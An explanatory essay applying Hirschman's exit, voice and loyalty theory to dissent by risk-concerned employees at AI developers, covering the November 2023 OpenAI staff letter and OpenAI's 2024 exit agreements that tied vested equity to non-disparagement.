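# How risk-concerned staff dissent inside AI developers, seen through Hirschman's exit, voice and loyalty

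## Hirschman's theory of exit, voice and loyalty

In his book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert O. Hirschman (1915–2012) explained how people react when an organization they belong to, or a firm they buy from, gets worse. Exit means leaving the organization, or credibly threatening to. Voice means any attempt to change its conduct by speaking or organizing. Loyalty is an attachment that makes a member slower to leave than the facts alone would. Political scientists have since applied the terms to migration and party politics, and organizational psychologists have applied them to unhappy employees.

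The theory also applies to some employees of AI developers, the companies that build the most capable AI systems, who think their employer's work could cause severe harm and is not cautious enough. Since late 2023, these risk-concerned staff have argued with their managers, threatened together to quit, resigned quietly, resigned and denounced the company, or stayed and refused to do certain work. Hirschman's central worry is relevant to all of them: if leaving is easy, the people who would have fought hardest against a decline may leave before they try to stop it.

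### How an organization learns that it is getting worse

Hirschman assumed that every firm, association and government will at some point lapse from efficient or proper conduct, often for accidental reasons, and that many of these lapses can be repaired. He thought economists had paid them too little attention. In the standard picture of competition, a firm that performs worse loses its customers to a better firm, and its fate doesn't matter. Hirschman objected that a rich society produces enough surplus to support badly run organizations for years, so they may fail very slowly, and that a firm's collapse wastes people and capital that a timely repair would have saved. There may also be no replacement for a school system or a state.

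Hirschman asked what makes managers notice a decline and respond to it. One answer is exit. Customers stop buying or members leave, income falls, and managers look for the cause. The other is voice. People complain to the managers, appeal to someone above them, or protest in public. In *Exit and voice*, an entry in a dictionary of economics, Hirschman (2008) describes exit as withdrawal from an unsatisfactory relationship and voice as an attempt to improve it through communication. He adds that a person may use both. Economists had mostly studied exit, while political scientists had mostly studied voice, and he wanted each group to take the other's mechanism seriously.

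An advantage of exit is that a customer who switches brands does not have to explain herself or persuade anyone. But Hirschman pointed out that exit repairs a firm only if some customers are alert and others are inert. The alert customers warn managers by leaving early, while the inert ones stay and give the firm the money and time to recover. If every customer were alert, the firm would go bankrupt before it could respond. Exit can also fail when several firms decline in the same way. Each firm loses dissatisfied customers but gains those leaving its competitors, so no firm's sales fall and no manager learns of the problem.

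Rudolf Klein, a scholar of health policy who revisited the theory after ten years in *Models of Man and Models of Policy*, notes that exit may be an ambiguous signal, because even when managers can clearly see that members have left, they cannot tell why. Voice gives them much more information. With voice, a firm also loses the comfortable option of getting rid of its most demanding customers.

In *"Exit, Voice, and Loyalty": Further Reflections*, a later essay on his own book, Hirschman recalls that he had treated exit as generally costless, except where loyalty is present, and voice as typically costly, because people who want to influence an organization spend time, effort and perhaps money on it. The result of voice is also uncertain, whereas someone who leaves for a competitor knows roughly what she will get.

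Hirschman made the comparison in words and diagrams, but a little notation makes it shorter. Let *Q* be the value to a member of the organization as it used to be, *A* the value of her best alternative, *c* the cost of speaking up, and *p* the chance that her speaking up restores *Q*. Suppose that she can still leave if voice fails. Leaving now gives her *A*. Speaking first gives her *pQ* + (1 − *p*)*A* − *c*. Voice is therefore worth the trouble only when

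*p*(*Q* − *A*) > *c*.

A member who thinks she has no influence (*p* near zero) will not complain. Neither will a member with an excellent alternative. If the competitor is as good as her own organization was at its best, *Q* − *A* is zero, so even a successful complaint would gain her nothing to justify the effort.

The political philosopher Brian Barry questioned the first of these in his 1974 review of the book. A repaired organization benefits all of its members, including those who kept quiet, and a single complaint rarely decides anything, so a self-interested member would let others do the complaining. Barry's objection is a good one, and it explains why so much voice is collective. People sign petitions together because a joint demand is more likely to succeed and divides the effort among them. Hirschman gave a different reply in the later essay, conceding that he had underrated voice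 in some situations, including those where the effort becomes a benefit because people want to take part in the cause.

### The members who care most tend to leave first

Hirschman got the idea for the book from the Nigerian state railway, one of the development projects he studied in several countries in the 1960s. The railway was losing traffic to trucks even on long hauls, where rail should have had the advantage, such as carrying peanuts some 800 miles from the north of the country to the ports. On the usual reasoning, competition from trucks should also have forced the railway to improve, but it did not.

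Hirschman's explanation was that the railway had lost its critics to trucks. Shippers who cared about prompt and careful delivery had switched. Had they been stuck with the railway, they would have been ready, in his phrase, to "raise hell" with the government until somebody reformed the railway. Losing their business hardly frightened the managers, who expected the national treasury to cover any deficit. Exit had therefore removed voice without itself pushing the railway to improve.

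He saw the same pattern in American schools. When public schools deteriorate, the parents who care most about education move their children to private ones. Their departure may give the public schools a small push to improve, but Hirschman thought this mattered much less than the loss of parents who would otherwise have attended meetings and fought the school board. He was arguing against the economist Milton Friedman, who had proposed vouchers that parents could spend at any approved school. Friedman had written that without vouchers parents could express their views only through "cumbrous political channels." Hirschman replied that someone with less training in economics might think that stating one's views is the direct way to express them.

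When quality falls, the most demanding members can be the first to leave, whereas a price rise first drives away the buyers who barely thought the product worth buying. Let *s* be a buyer's surplus, the amount by which the product is worth more to her than her next best option. She leaves when a price increase exceeds *s*, and since everyone faces the same increase, the buyers with the smallest *s* leave first. A fall in quality hurts some buyers more than others. For each buyer, let *e* be the price increase that would hurt her as much as the fall in quality does. A buyer who hardly notices quality has an *e* close to zero. A connoisseur's *e* may be large enough to exceed her *s*, so she can be among the first to leave even though she valued the product more than anyone.

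Summaries often omit Hirschman's condition that the connoisseur leaves early only if something better is available, usually at a higher price. If every alternative is worse than the declining product, she stays and complains while less particular customers switch to something cheaper. He therefore expected voice to be strongest at the top of any quality range, where customers have nothing better to switch to, and weakest in the middle and at the bottom.

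An organization may come to welcome its critics' departure. Hirschman described what he called the lazy monopoly, an organization comfortable in its mediocrity that is relieved to have a little competition because it draws away the troublemakers. He saw the same pattern in politics. Latin American rulers had long encouraged their opponents to go into exile, and he suggested that the region's generous practice of asylum might almost be called a conspiracy in restraint of voice. A Colombian law paid former presidents as many dollars if they lived abroad as it paid them pesos if they lived at home. Since a dollar was worth several pesos, the law gave them a strong reason to live abroad.

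Hirschman offered cases and a mechanism but no measurements, and later work on schools does not straightforwardly support him. In *Competitive Effects of Means-Tested School Vouchers*, David Figlio and Cassandra Hart (2014) found that Florida public schools facing more private competition improved their test scores somewhat after the state announced a voucher program. Unlike the Nigerian railway, though, those schools stood to lose money with each pupil who left. Whether exit harms or improves an organization seems to depend heavily on whether the people in charge feel the loss. After East Germany collapsed in 1989, Hirschman revised his view of how far exit weakens voice.

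In *Taking Voice Seriously*, written fifty years after Hirschman's book, the political scientist Leonard Schoppa defends voice, the less fashionable half of the theory. He argues that limits on exit push people into collective action, which conveys information as well as displeasure. In his view, some recent theorists overlooked this when they concluded that power comes only from being able to leave easily, and that the way to help the weak is therefore to give them more choices. On Schoppa's account, people have power when leaving is easy and also when it is hard, because those who cannot leave will organize. They are badly placed in between, when the most capable can leave and everyone else is left behind without them.

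### Loyalty, and the threat to leave

If the people most needed for voice are the quickest to leave, something has to keep them there for a while, and Hirschman argued that loyalty does this. A loyal member finds it hard to leave, so she stays for a time and looks for ways to put things right. In his account, loyalty rests on an expectation that someone will act or that something will change, often through the member's own influence, rather than on blind devotion.

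In the notation above, let *L* be the amount by which attachment lowers the value of leaving. Voice is now worthwhile when *p*(*Q* − *A* + *L*) > *c*. In the earlier case where the alternative is as good as the organization at its best, *Q* − *A* is zero, so nobody would speak up without loyalty, but some members will if they are loyal. This agrees with Hirschman's claim that loyalty is most useful where it looks most irrational, when a member is strongly attached to an organization that closely resembles the alternative.

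Too much loyalty weakens voice. Much of voice's force comes from the possibility that the speaker might leave, whether she says so or others simply understand it. If *L* is so large that she would stay even after a refusal, managers who know this have little reason to listen. Hirschman therefore wanted members to be reluctant to leave but able to. He recognized that an available exit makes people less willing to develop voice but makes the voice they do use more effective. Political scientists have since modeled the threat of exit with game theory. The encyclopedia entry *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* adds that the effect of the threat depends on who is leaving, when, and how the departure affects decision-makers' interests.

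Organizations can also punish members for leaving. The penalties Hirschman listed include the loss of lifelong friends, defamation, loss of livelihood and, in gangs and some political parties, death. Such penalties keep members from leaving, as loyalty does, but they do not support voice in the same way, because a member who cannot risk leaving cannot threaten to. An organization strong enough to punish leaving is often strong enough to punish criticism too.

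Hirschman treated the difficulty of joining an organization separately. Elliot Aronson and Judson Mills had shown in a 1959 experiment that students who went through an embarrassing initiation to join a discussion group rated a dull discussion more highly than students who got in easily. Hirschman inferred that people who gave up a lot to join an organization will be slow to admit that it is declining. But he expected that once they did admit it, they would be unusually active in trying to repair it, to vindicate their earlier judgement. He outlined an experiment to test this conjecture but reported no results.

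### When the harm follows the leaver

In the cases described so far, people who leave are rid of the problem. A driver who switches to another make of car no longer cares how the old one is built. But people who leave some organizations can still be affected by what those organizations do, and the part of the book about them matters most for employees who fear what their employer is making.

Economists define a public good as something everyone in a community consumes whether or not they pay for it, such as national defence or clean air. Hirschman added public evils, which are harms that affect everyone in the same way. A parent who moves a child to a private school still lives in a town whose future workers and voters are educated at the public one. Similarly, an official who resigns from a government is still affected by its foreign policy. Full exit is impossible in these cases because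 people can stop contributing to the organization but can't escape the effects of what it does.

A member in this position has a reason to stay that the car buyer never has, because she will suffer along with everybody else if her departure makes the organization behave worse. Staying can therefore be reasonable. Hirschman thought it could also go badly wrong, because the more dangerous the organization becomes, the more important it seems to have someone decent inside it. Members can use this argument to postpone resignation indefinitely, and opportunists can use it as easily as honest people.

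His example was the Vietnam War. Several senior officials in President Lyndon Johnson's administration doubted the escalation of the war, but they either stayed in office or left without protesting publicly. Hirschman conceded that when governments can do enormous damage, it could be valuable to have cautious people still inside when the decisive crisis arrives, even if they had kept their jobs by being spineless, provided they showed courage at that point. But he did not think there was a shortage of officials willing to wait.

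Hirschman took the details from James C. Thomson Jr., an East Asia specialist who had worked in the White House and the State Department and published *How Could Vietnam Happen?* in 1968. Thomson described an "effectiveness trap" in which officials stayed silent on one issue to keep their influence for a later one. He also wrote that when George Ball, the under secretary of state, argued against escalation, his colleagues made him the house devil's advocate and invited him at intervals to state his case. Ball could feel that he had fought for what was right, the others could feel that they had heard the opposing view, and the escalation continued. When Bill Moyers, another doubter, came into a meeting, Johnson is said to have greeted him with "Well, here comes Mr. Stop-the-Bombing."

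Hirschman argues that the official dissenter in these stories gets a hearing because he has accepted a role that makes him predictable. Colleagues discount in advance what they know he will say. In return for his seat, he has given up his strongest weapon, the threat to resign in protest. City Ethics, an organization concerned with ethics in local government, applies this point to local officials and adds that the dissenter also agrees to keep the process secret, so the public never learns what a resignation would have revealed. It also observes that loyalty in a deteriorating local government tends to consist of silence. It suggests that most people are loyal to particular individuals rather than to the organization as a whole, and so keep quiet when those individuals do wrong.

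The alternative to staying is to leave and say why. Hirschman held that because the leaver still cares what the organization does, she is choosing between voice from inside and voice from outside. She has to judge when she could fight the policy more effectively from outside. An ordinary customer can leave in silence and still do everything the theory of exit requires, but an official who leaves a dangerous government in silence gives up her influence within it and gains none outside.

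### Silence and neglect

Hirschman's three terms leave out what most people do most of the time, which is to put up with things, as the encyclopedia entry just mentioned points out. The entry also argues that he treats loyalty almost entirely as a brake on exit and voice, and rarely as a response in its own right. He later accepted part of the criticism, writing that choosing the best mixture of exit and voice is a problem of the rich. In most of history both have been scarce, even when people had good reason to be discontented.

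Barry's review had already suggested a tidier arrangement, in which a dissatisfied person decides whether to leave and whether to speak, in any combination. For employees, this gives four positions.

| | Speaks | Says nothing |
|---|---|---|
| **Stays** | Internal voice (to colleagues, managers or the board) or external voice (to regulators, journalists or the public) | Silence, which may be patient loyalty or neglect |
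| **Leaves** | Loud exit: resigns and publicly gives the employer's conduct as a reason | Quiet exit: resigns without public criticism |

Workplace psychologists added neglect as a fourth response. In *Exit, Voice, Loyalty, and Neglect as Responses to Job Dissatisfaction*, Dan Farrell (1983) mapped descriptions of what employees do in a bad job by how similar people judged them to be. Neglect covers lateness, absence, carelessness and loss of interest. The usual scheme sorts the four responses by whether they are active or passive, and whether they are constructive or destructive to the employee's relationship with the employer. Voice is active and constructive, exit is active and destructive, loyalty (waiting hopefully for better times) is passive and constructive, and neglect is passive and destructive.

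"Destructive" here describes the effect on the employment relationship and is not a moral judgement. An engineer who resigns from a firm that is poisoning a river has acted destructively in this sense. The scheme comes from research on job satisfaction, so applying it to complaints about harm to third parties requires some care.

Caryl Rusbult, Farrell and colleagues (1988), in *Impact of Exchange Variables on Exit, Voice, Loyalty, and Neglect*, tested a model of which employees choose each response across three studies. Employees who had been satisfied before things went wrong and had invested heavily in their jobs tended towards voice and loyalty. Those who had invested little tended towards exit and neglect, and good outside offers encouraged exit. The first finding supports Hirschman, since past attachment does seem to lead to attempts at repair. Michael Withey and William Cooper (1989),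 in *Predicting Exit, Voice, Loyalty, and Neglect*, found less support for Hirschman. Voice was the hardest response to predict, and the employees who counted as loyal on their scale looked more trapped than devoted.

Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, interviewed 40 employees, and 34 recalled at least one occasion when they had felt unable to raise an important concern with a superior. Many feared being seen as troublemakers, and many thought that speaking up would change nothing. The sample is too small to put much weight on the number, but the first reason corresponds to *c* in Hirschman's calculation and the second to *p*. Ethan Burris, James Detert and Dan Chiaburu (2008), in *Quitting Before Leaving*, found that employees who already intended to quit spoke up less, so an organization can stop hearing from critics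 some time before they leave.

Almost all of this work concerns ordinary grievances such as pay, supervision and working conditions. Employees who believe their company may cause a catastrophe have a different kind of stake, so findings from restaurants and offices are only a first guess at how they will behave.

### The terms inside an AI developer

The members in this report are employees: the researchers and engineers who train AI systems, the safety staff who test them and look for ways to control them, and people in policy and security. Hirschman wrote mainly about customers and about members of parties and associations. Unlike those groups, employees are paid by the organization, so if they leave they lose their salary and any unvested equity, the company shares they have not yet earned. But experienced AI researchers are scarce and rival companies want them, so many can replace the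 income quickly. They can also go to a university, a government body or a nonprofit, usually for much less money, or found a company, as Dario Amodei and several colleagues did when they left OpenAI and started Anthropic in 2021.

Staff departures affect a company less straightforwardly than a fall in sales. When a developer loses a leading engineer, it loses someone who improves its systems, and its executives will notice within weeks. The departure of a safety researcher who kept asking for longer tests may deprive them of expertise they value, but it may also remove an obstacle. How they see it depends on what they want, which illustrates the encyclopedia entry's point about decision-makers' interests. If they see mainly an obstacle, risk-concerned staff are in the position of the Nigerian shippers, whose departure troubled nobody with the power to change the railway.

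Exit also fails to protect employees who believe that a powerful AI system could do harm across the world, because they would be exposed to that harm wherever they worked. They may even add to the danger if they take their skills to a competitor and so speed up the race. This is an extreme version of Hirschman's public evil, and both of his predictions should apply. Some people will stay too long because the stakes seem to require their presence. Others will have reason to speak out publicly when they leave. The official dissenter also has an obvious counterpart in the safety specialist whose objections everyone expects and notes before the launch goes ahead. One test of whether a given safety team is in that position is whether its objections have ever delayed anything the company badly wanted to do.

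"Decline" is the hardest of Hirschman's terms to apply to AI developers. When a railway declines, its trains run late, and nobody disputes that this is bad. An AI developer may be growing quickly and releasing better products every few months while its risk-concerned staff see it getting steadily worse. To them, decline means that the company accepts more danger for each precaution it takes. It may shorten its tests, weaken a commitment, or move staff and computing power from safety research to products. It may also keep the same precautions while its systems become more capable, until those precautions are no longer adequate.

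Colleagues can see the same events as improvements. A faster release gives more people a useful tool, and revenue pays for research, including safety research. Some employees think the feared harms are remote or exaggerated. Others share the fear but still want their company to move fast, so that it reaches the most powerful systems before a less careful rival does. All of these employees may care about safety and still disagree about what makes the world safer, and pointing to a release timetable cannot settle that disagreement.

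Hirschman foresaw that members might disagree about what counts as decline, though he discussed this in connection with political parties. For most of the book he assumed that everyone agrees, but in one chapter he used a model by the economist Harold Hotelling in which members hold positions along a line, and any move by the organization brings it closer to some and further from others. Hirschman argued that a party's most extreme supporters have every incentive to press for influence inside it because they have no other party to go to, whereas many people concluded from the model that the party could safely ignore them for that reason. As an example of such influence, he pointed to the Republicans' nomination of the very conservative Barry Goldwater for president in 1964.

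If this is right, risk-concerned staff should behave differently from one developer to another. At a company they regard as the most careful in the industry, they have good reason to stay and argue, like Goldwater's supporters, because a move to any competitor would be a step down. At a company they regard as less careful, they may be able to move to a better employer. If they leave, the remaining staff will be, on average, more comfortable with the company's direction, and each later objector will face a larger majority who think the company has improved.

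## The threatened walkout at OpenAI in November 2023

In 2023 a nonprofit board controlled OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and could dismiss its chief executive. The board's duty was to the nonprofit's mission of ensuring that advanced AI benefits everyone, not to investors. In November it dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and the board reinstated him within five days of his dismissal. The episode shows how much a threat of exit can achieve at an AI developer, although the staff who made the threat were not, as a group, asking for more caution.

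### The five days

On Friday, November 17, OpenAI announced that the board had fired Altman and that Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, would be interim chief executive. The directors said only that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Four of the six had voted to fire him: Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist; Helen Toner, who worked on AI policy; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora. They also removed Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, from the board, and he then resigned from the company.

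By Saturday the staff had reason to worry about money. Investors led by the venture firm Thrive Capital had been about to buy shares from employees at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, but Reuters' *OpenAI's $86 billion share sale in jeopardy after Altman firing* (2023) relayed a report that the sale was now in doubt. The investors had not yet sent the money, and Fortune (2023) judged that the deal would almost certainly fail without Altman.

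Late on Sunday the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming company Twitch. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor and the supplier of its computing power, announced that Altman would lead a new AI research unit at Microsoft and offered jobs in the unit to everyone at OpenAI. *Sharks are circling OpenAI on the hunt for AI talent* (Jones, 2023) reported that Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, was also trying to recruit OpenAI's staff.

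The letter appeared on Monday. Its signatories said they "may choose to resign" and join Microsoft, and that they would do so imminently unless every director resigned and the board reinstated Altman and Brockman. According to Mobile World Live, they also wanted two new independent directors, naming Bret Taylor, a technology executive, and Will Hurd, a former congressman. Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* reported that about 500 people, including several executives, had signed initially. By the end of the day, 747 of 770 employees (97 percent) had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). The Associated Press (2023), which obtained a copy, could not confirm that every signature came from an employee. Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal on Friday, also signed and said he deeply regretted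 his part in it.

The other three directors did not agree to Altman's return until late on Tuesday. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever gave up their seats. D'Angelo stayed on a new board with Taylor as chairman and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, so the staff did not get everything they had asked for. Altman did not immediately regain a seat on the board. The share sale resumed. Heeter and Clark reported in *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns* that investors would buy up to $1 billion of stock, and possibly more. Divided equally among 770 people, $1 billion would be about $1.3 million each, though holdings were far from equal and some sellers could be outside investors.

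### When an organization gives way

Hirschman held that voice gains force from the possibility of exit. Clark, Golder and Golder (2017), in *An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics*, turned his framework into a game that shows when this is true. Their players are a citizen and a government, but an employee and a board will do as well. Before the game starts, the board has taken something from the employee that is worth 1 to whichever of them has it. At OpenAI this was the choice of who would run the company. Three other quantities decide the outcome:

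- *E* is what the employee gets by leaving. Staying and putting up with the loss counts as 0.
- *c* is again the cost of speaking up, and is always more than 0.
- *S* is what it is worth to the board that she stays. (Clark and colleagues write this as *L*, the letter used above for the member's own attachment.)

The employee moves first and can leave, speak up, or stay and say nothing. If she speaks up, the board can give way or ignore her. If it ignores her, she decides whether to leave or stay.

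Solving such a game starts with the last move. An employee whom the board has ignored gets *E* − *c* if she leaves and −*c* if she stays, so she leaves when *E* is above 0. The board can work this out before it answers her. If it gives way, it loses the disputed benefit but keeps the employee, who is worth *S* to it. If it ignores her and she stays, it keeps both, worth 1 + *S*, which is always more than *S*. A board that is sure she will stay therefore ignores her, however valuable she is. If it ignores her and she leaves, it keeps only the benefit, worth 1, so a board that expects her to leave gives way when *S* is greater than 1.

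Voice therefore succeeds only when the employee has a credible exit (*E* > 0) and the board values her staying more than the thing in dispute (*S* > 1). She can foresee the board's response, so if it would ignore her, she avoids the trouble of speaking and either leaves at once or stays silently. If it would give way, she speaks only when winning is worth the trouble, that is, when 1 − *c* is at least *E*.

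The numbers in this table are invented, and *c* is 0.1 throughout.

| Invented case | *E* | *S* | Board's payoff if it gives way | Board's payoff if it ignores her | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly the whole staff, with jobs waiting | 0.4 | 5 | 5 | 1 | They speak, and the board gives way |
| One safety researcher, with a job waiting | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | She leaves without speaking |
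| Nearly the whole staff, with nowhere to go | −0.5 | 5 | 5 | 6 | They stay and say nothing |

The safety researcher's option to leave is as good as anyone else's, but it gives her no influence. She gets 0.4 by leaving at once and 0.3 by speaking first and then leaving. If ten such researchers, each worth 0.2 to the board, jointly threatened to leave over a single demand, the board would lose 2 by refusing and 1 by agreeing, so it would give way. If they decided separately, the board would lose less from each departure than from a concession, and it could lose all ten without changing its mind. The model also assumes that *S* is positive, which may not hold where executives see a researcher as an obstacle.

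In November 2023 both conditions seemed to hold. Microsoft's offer gave the staff somewhere to go, and 97 percent of them signed, so OpenAI stood to lose almost everyone who could run it. At least one director reasoned much as the model predicts. At a trial in 2026, Sutskever testified that he came to support Altman's reinstatement after Microsoft had offered to hire everyone and most had threatened to quit. *Sutskever's concerns about OpenAI collapse led to his turnaround on Altman* (Hemmadi, 2026) reports that he believed "the company would be destroyed" otherwise.

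But *S* depends on what the board wants, and a nonprofit board need not want the company to survive in all circumstances. The letter alleged that directors had told the executives that letting OpenAI be destroyed could be consistent with its mission. Sutskever later testified that Toner had said something to that effect and that he had disagreed at the time. For a director who believed this, *S* might be below 1, in which case no number of resignations would have persuaded her. This may help explain why three directors were still holding out after 747 people had signed.

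Investors, like the staff, pressed the board to bring Altman back, and Microsoft had influence of its own. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that he and his colleagues had discussed 14 possible directors for OpenAI in case Altman returned. According to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster*, they vetoed at least two, though Nadella called their input suggestions. The staff's best outside option therefore came from a company with its own interest in the outcome, so it is hard to say how far their letter would have got without Microsoft.

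Clark and colleagues also ask why such fights happen at all. In a longer version of their game, the board first decides whether to take the benefit. If it depends on its employees and knows that they could leave, it can foresee having to back down, so it doesn't take the benefit. On this view, the directors must have misjudged their staff. That fits Sutskever's testimony that his colleagues on the board had rushed, lacked experience and accepted poor legal advice.

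In their model, Clark and colleagues assume that the group has already solved Barry's problem of getting self-interested people to act together. This problem was easier to solve at OpenAI because the same offer was open to everyone, executives signed early, and nobody had to resign before the board answered.

### Was it a bluff?

Some of the signatories apparently never meant to leave. Sohail's *Most OpenAI Employees Did Not Want To Work For Microsoft* relays a Business Insider report in which current and former employees described the threatened move as a bluff. Microsoft had promised to match their pay, but only verbally, and one employee doubted that it would make up for lost OpenAI equity. Another said that nobody wanted to work at Microsoft because it was so slow. These accounts were anonymous and given after the threat had succeeded, so they don't establish how many people would have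 stayed.

If the accounts are right, *E* was below 0 for many of the staff, and a board that knew this should have ignored them. But the board could not know. Clark and colleagues show that people with no credible exit can still win when the other side is unsure about them, and we can use their payoffs to calculate how unsure it has to be. Let *q* be the probability the board puts on the staff leaving. Ignoring them is then worth 1 + (1 − *q*)*S* on average, and giving way is worth *S*, so giving way is better when *q* is greater than 1/*S*. With the invented value of 5 for *S*, any probability above 20 percent is enough. A threat from nearly everyone can thus succeed even if the board thinks it is probably a bluff, because the loss would be so large if the staff did leave.

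### Why they signed

Loyalty to Altman is the simplest explanation for the threatened walkout, and many signatories were no doubt sincere, but a signature is weak evidence that its owner trusted him. The staff demanded his return, and Noam Brown, a research scientist who signed, wrote that "Everyone at @OpenAI is united" and that without Altman and Brockman there would be no OpenAI left to govern. Yet two of the most senior signatories, Sutskever and Murati, had serious complaints about Altman. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reported that Sutskever had spent about a year gathering evidence of what he called a "consistent pattern of lying." He had also written a 52-page memo on it for the independent directors, and said that most or all of its screenshots came from Murati. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman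 sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reported her testimony that Altman would tell one person one thing and another person the opposite.

The staff also had a lot of money at stake. Besides the shares they were about to sell, Sohail's article gives typical base salaries of $300,000 and up, and equity packages of about $2 million over four years. One employee said that Altman was not the best chief executive but that millions of dollars depended on the company's valuation. Money is a plausible motive because Altman's return was the most likely way to rescue the share sale, but it can't be the whole explanation for everyone. Sutskever, who owned a large stake, said under oath that he had not been worried about losing it.

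Some employees told Business Insider that they had felt pressure to sign. The numbers are consistent with this, because a refusal stands out once 700 of 770 colleagues have signed. They are equally consistent with people learning about the letter at different times on a hectic Monday. No published account shows how many signed against their own judgement.

In the letter, staff criticised how the board had acted and complained that the directors had still not clearly explained the dismissal (The Decoder, 2023). The board's later accounts suggest that this complaint was fair. At the trial, Toner described "a pattern of behavior" rather than a single cause, concerning Altman's honesty and his resistance to board oversight, according to Fortune (2026). The staff heard none of this detail in November 2023. Nadella, who had far better access, testified that he never got clarity about the lack of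 candor either. Had they seen the memo, some employees might have sided with the board, though others could have found a collection of screenshots unconvincing. The directors had used their formal power to dismiss Altman without first voicing their concerns to the people whose support they would need afterwards.

At least one signatory was worried about safety. Rosie Campbell, who worked at OpenAI on preparing the world for superhuman AI, told the jury she signed because she feared her colleagues would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she thought even less likely to care about safety. Sutskever, who helped lead a team working on the safety of future models, wanted to save the company. The 747 signatures therefore should not be counted as votes against caution. The directors' stated complaint was about honesty and oversight, which matter to anyone relying on a board to restrain a dangerous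 project, but the dismissal was not plainly a dispute about risk.

Most of these accounts come from testimony given two and a half years later, in a lawsuit that Elon Musk, an early backer of OpenAI, brought over its turn to profit and lost before a jury. The witnesses had their own interests. Sutskever, for example, held OpenAI shares worth about $7 billion by then and ran a competing company. Even so, the accounts together support a mixture of motives better than any single one. Klein's point that managers cannot tell why members leave also applies here, since 747 people signed the same few demands for different reasons.

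### Who can make such a threat

In Brookings' *Researchers United?*, a venture capitalist cites Altman's return as evidence that the technical staff of AI companies may be the most powerful workforce in modern history. He argues that their scarcity lets them use this power to make AI safer, and repeats one technologist's estimate that perhaps 100 people in the world know how to make a state-of-the-art model. He admits that when people resign because they cannot change their company's direction, others take their place, often with similar ideas.

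The threatened walkout supports his claim about staff power better than his hope for how staff will use it. They used it to overrule the one body that could dismiss the chief executive, and they would have had just as much power if they had wanted the board to remove him. Clark and colleagues make the same point about governments, noting that giving in to citizens is not inherently good because the citizens may be defending an unfair advantage.

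The threat's force depended on how many people threatened to leave and how hard they would have been to replace. If the 23 employees who did not sign the letter had resigned in protest at Altman's return, OpenAI would have lost 3 percent of its staff. That would have troubled the company only if they included several of the few people who could train its next model. The safety researchers who left in 2024 went separately over several months, so OpenAI never faced the prospect of losing them all at once.

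## OpenAI's exit agreements and the threat to vested equity

Employees who resigned from OpenAI left one at a time, unlike the staff who threatened to leave together in November 2023. OpenAI asked each of them to sign exit papers that included a lifelong promise not to criticize the company. Anyone who refused could lose their vested equity, the company units they had already earned as part of their pay.

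*ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (Piper, 2024) disclosed OpenAI's exit agreements on May 17, 2024, the same week that Sutskever and Jan Leike, the two leaders of a safety team at OpenAI, resigned. Five days later, a second article, in Vox, drew on hundreds of pages of leaked documents. Most of the penalties Hirschman lists are for leaving, but OpenAI let people leave freely and penalized what they might say afterwards. This made it more expensive to leave and speak out than to leave quietly.

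### What a departing employee had to sign

The first document was a letter confirming the resignation. In the 2024 version, OpenAI (2024) told the employee that her equity units would stop vesting on her last day, and that she had to sign a "release of claims" within 60 days to keep those already vested. The release was a separate contract with 25 numbered clauses. It went much further than the usual general release, in which someone gives up the right to sue over past events.

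| Clause | What it meant for the employee |
|---|---|
| 1 | She keeps her vested units. OpenAI gives her nothing else. |
| 6 | She gives up her legal claims against OpenAI, including claims over retaliation and whistleblowing, except those that the law does not let her waive. |
| 10 | She keeps the terms secret forever, except from her lawyer, tax adviser, accountant and immediate family. |
| 11 | If she breaks the agreement, OpenAI can recover her units, damages and its legal costs. |
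| 14 | She makes no disparaging or derogatory statements about OpenAI, its officers, directors or investors to anyone else. |
| 20 | Disputes go to private arbitration instead of a court. |
| 24 | The agreement is void unless she signs within seven days. |

Clause 14 has no end date and no exception for true statements. It applies to statements made "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation," and a lawyer could argue that sober criticism of a safety decision falls outside those words. Few people would want to risk most of their savings on that argument. OpenAI made no matching promise not to disparage the employee.

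Piper reported that even acknowledging the agreement would break it. Clause 10 covers the agreement's terms, but a former employee who told a journalist "I have promised not to criticize OpenAI" would be disclosing a term, so in practice former employees could say little about it.

OpenAI held departing employees to the seven-day deadline rather than the 60-day one. When one asked for another week to review the papers, a company representative replied that the release "requires your signature within 7 days," according to Vox. When another asked for two more weeks, the representative warned that not signing "could impact your equity" and added that the company was going by the book. A week left little time to find a lawyer and get advice on a contract with millions of dollars at stake.

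The incorporation documents of Aestas, the holding company that managed employees' units, contained several ways to penalize a former employee. She would lose her vested units if she did not sign a general release within 60 days. OpenAI also had powers that did not depend on the release. If it had dismissed her, it could reduce her vested holdings to zero at its "sole and absolute discretion." It could also decide which employees took part in a sale of units.

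### Why OpenAI's units were not ordinary shares

OpenAI paid its staff partly in profit participation units, which Victor and Woo, in *OpenAI Wraps Up Tender as AI Talent War Heats Up*, describe as essentially rights to future profits. An employee of a public company such as Google can sell her vested shares on the stock market. OpenAI's units had no such market, so their owners had to wait for a tender offer, in which the company arranges for investors to buy units from staff. The share sale that Altman's dismissal put in doubt was a tender offer.

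This gave OpenAI a second threat. Vox described a former employee who declined to sign the first agreement and sought legal advice. OpenAI then sent him new papers in which it no longer said it could cancel his units, but warned that if he did not sign he would "not be eligible to participate in future tender events."

A unit that its owner cannot sell might still pay out profits one day, so excluding someone from sales is not quite confiscation. But OpenAI was spending heavily and nobody expected it to distribute profits soon, so a former employee would have noticed little difference between the two for years. The company could still truthfully say that it had never taken back anyone's vested equity.

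### Daniel Kokotajlo and the price of speech

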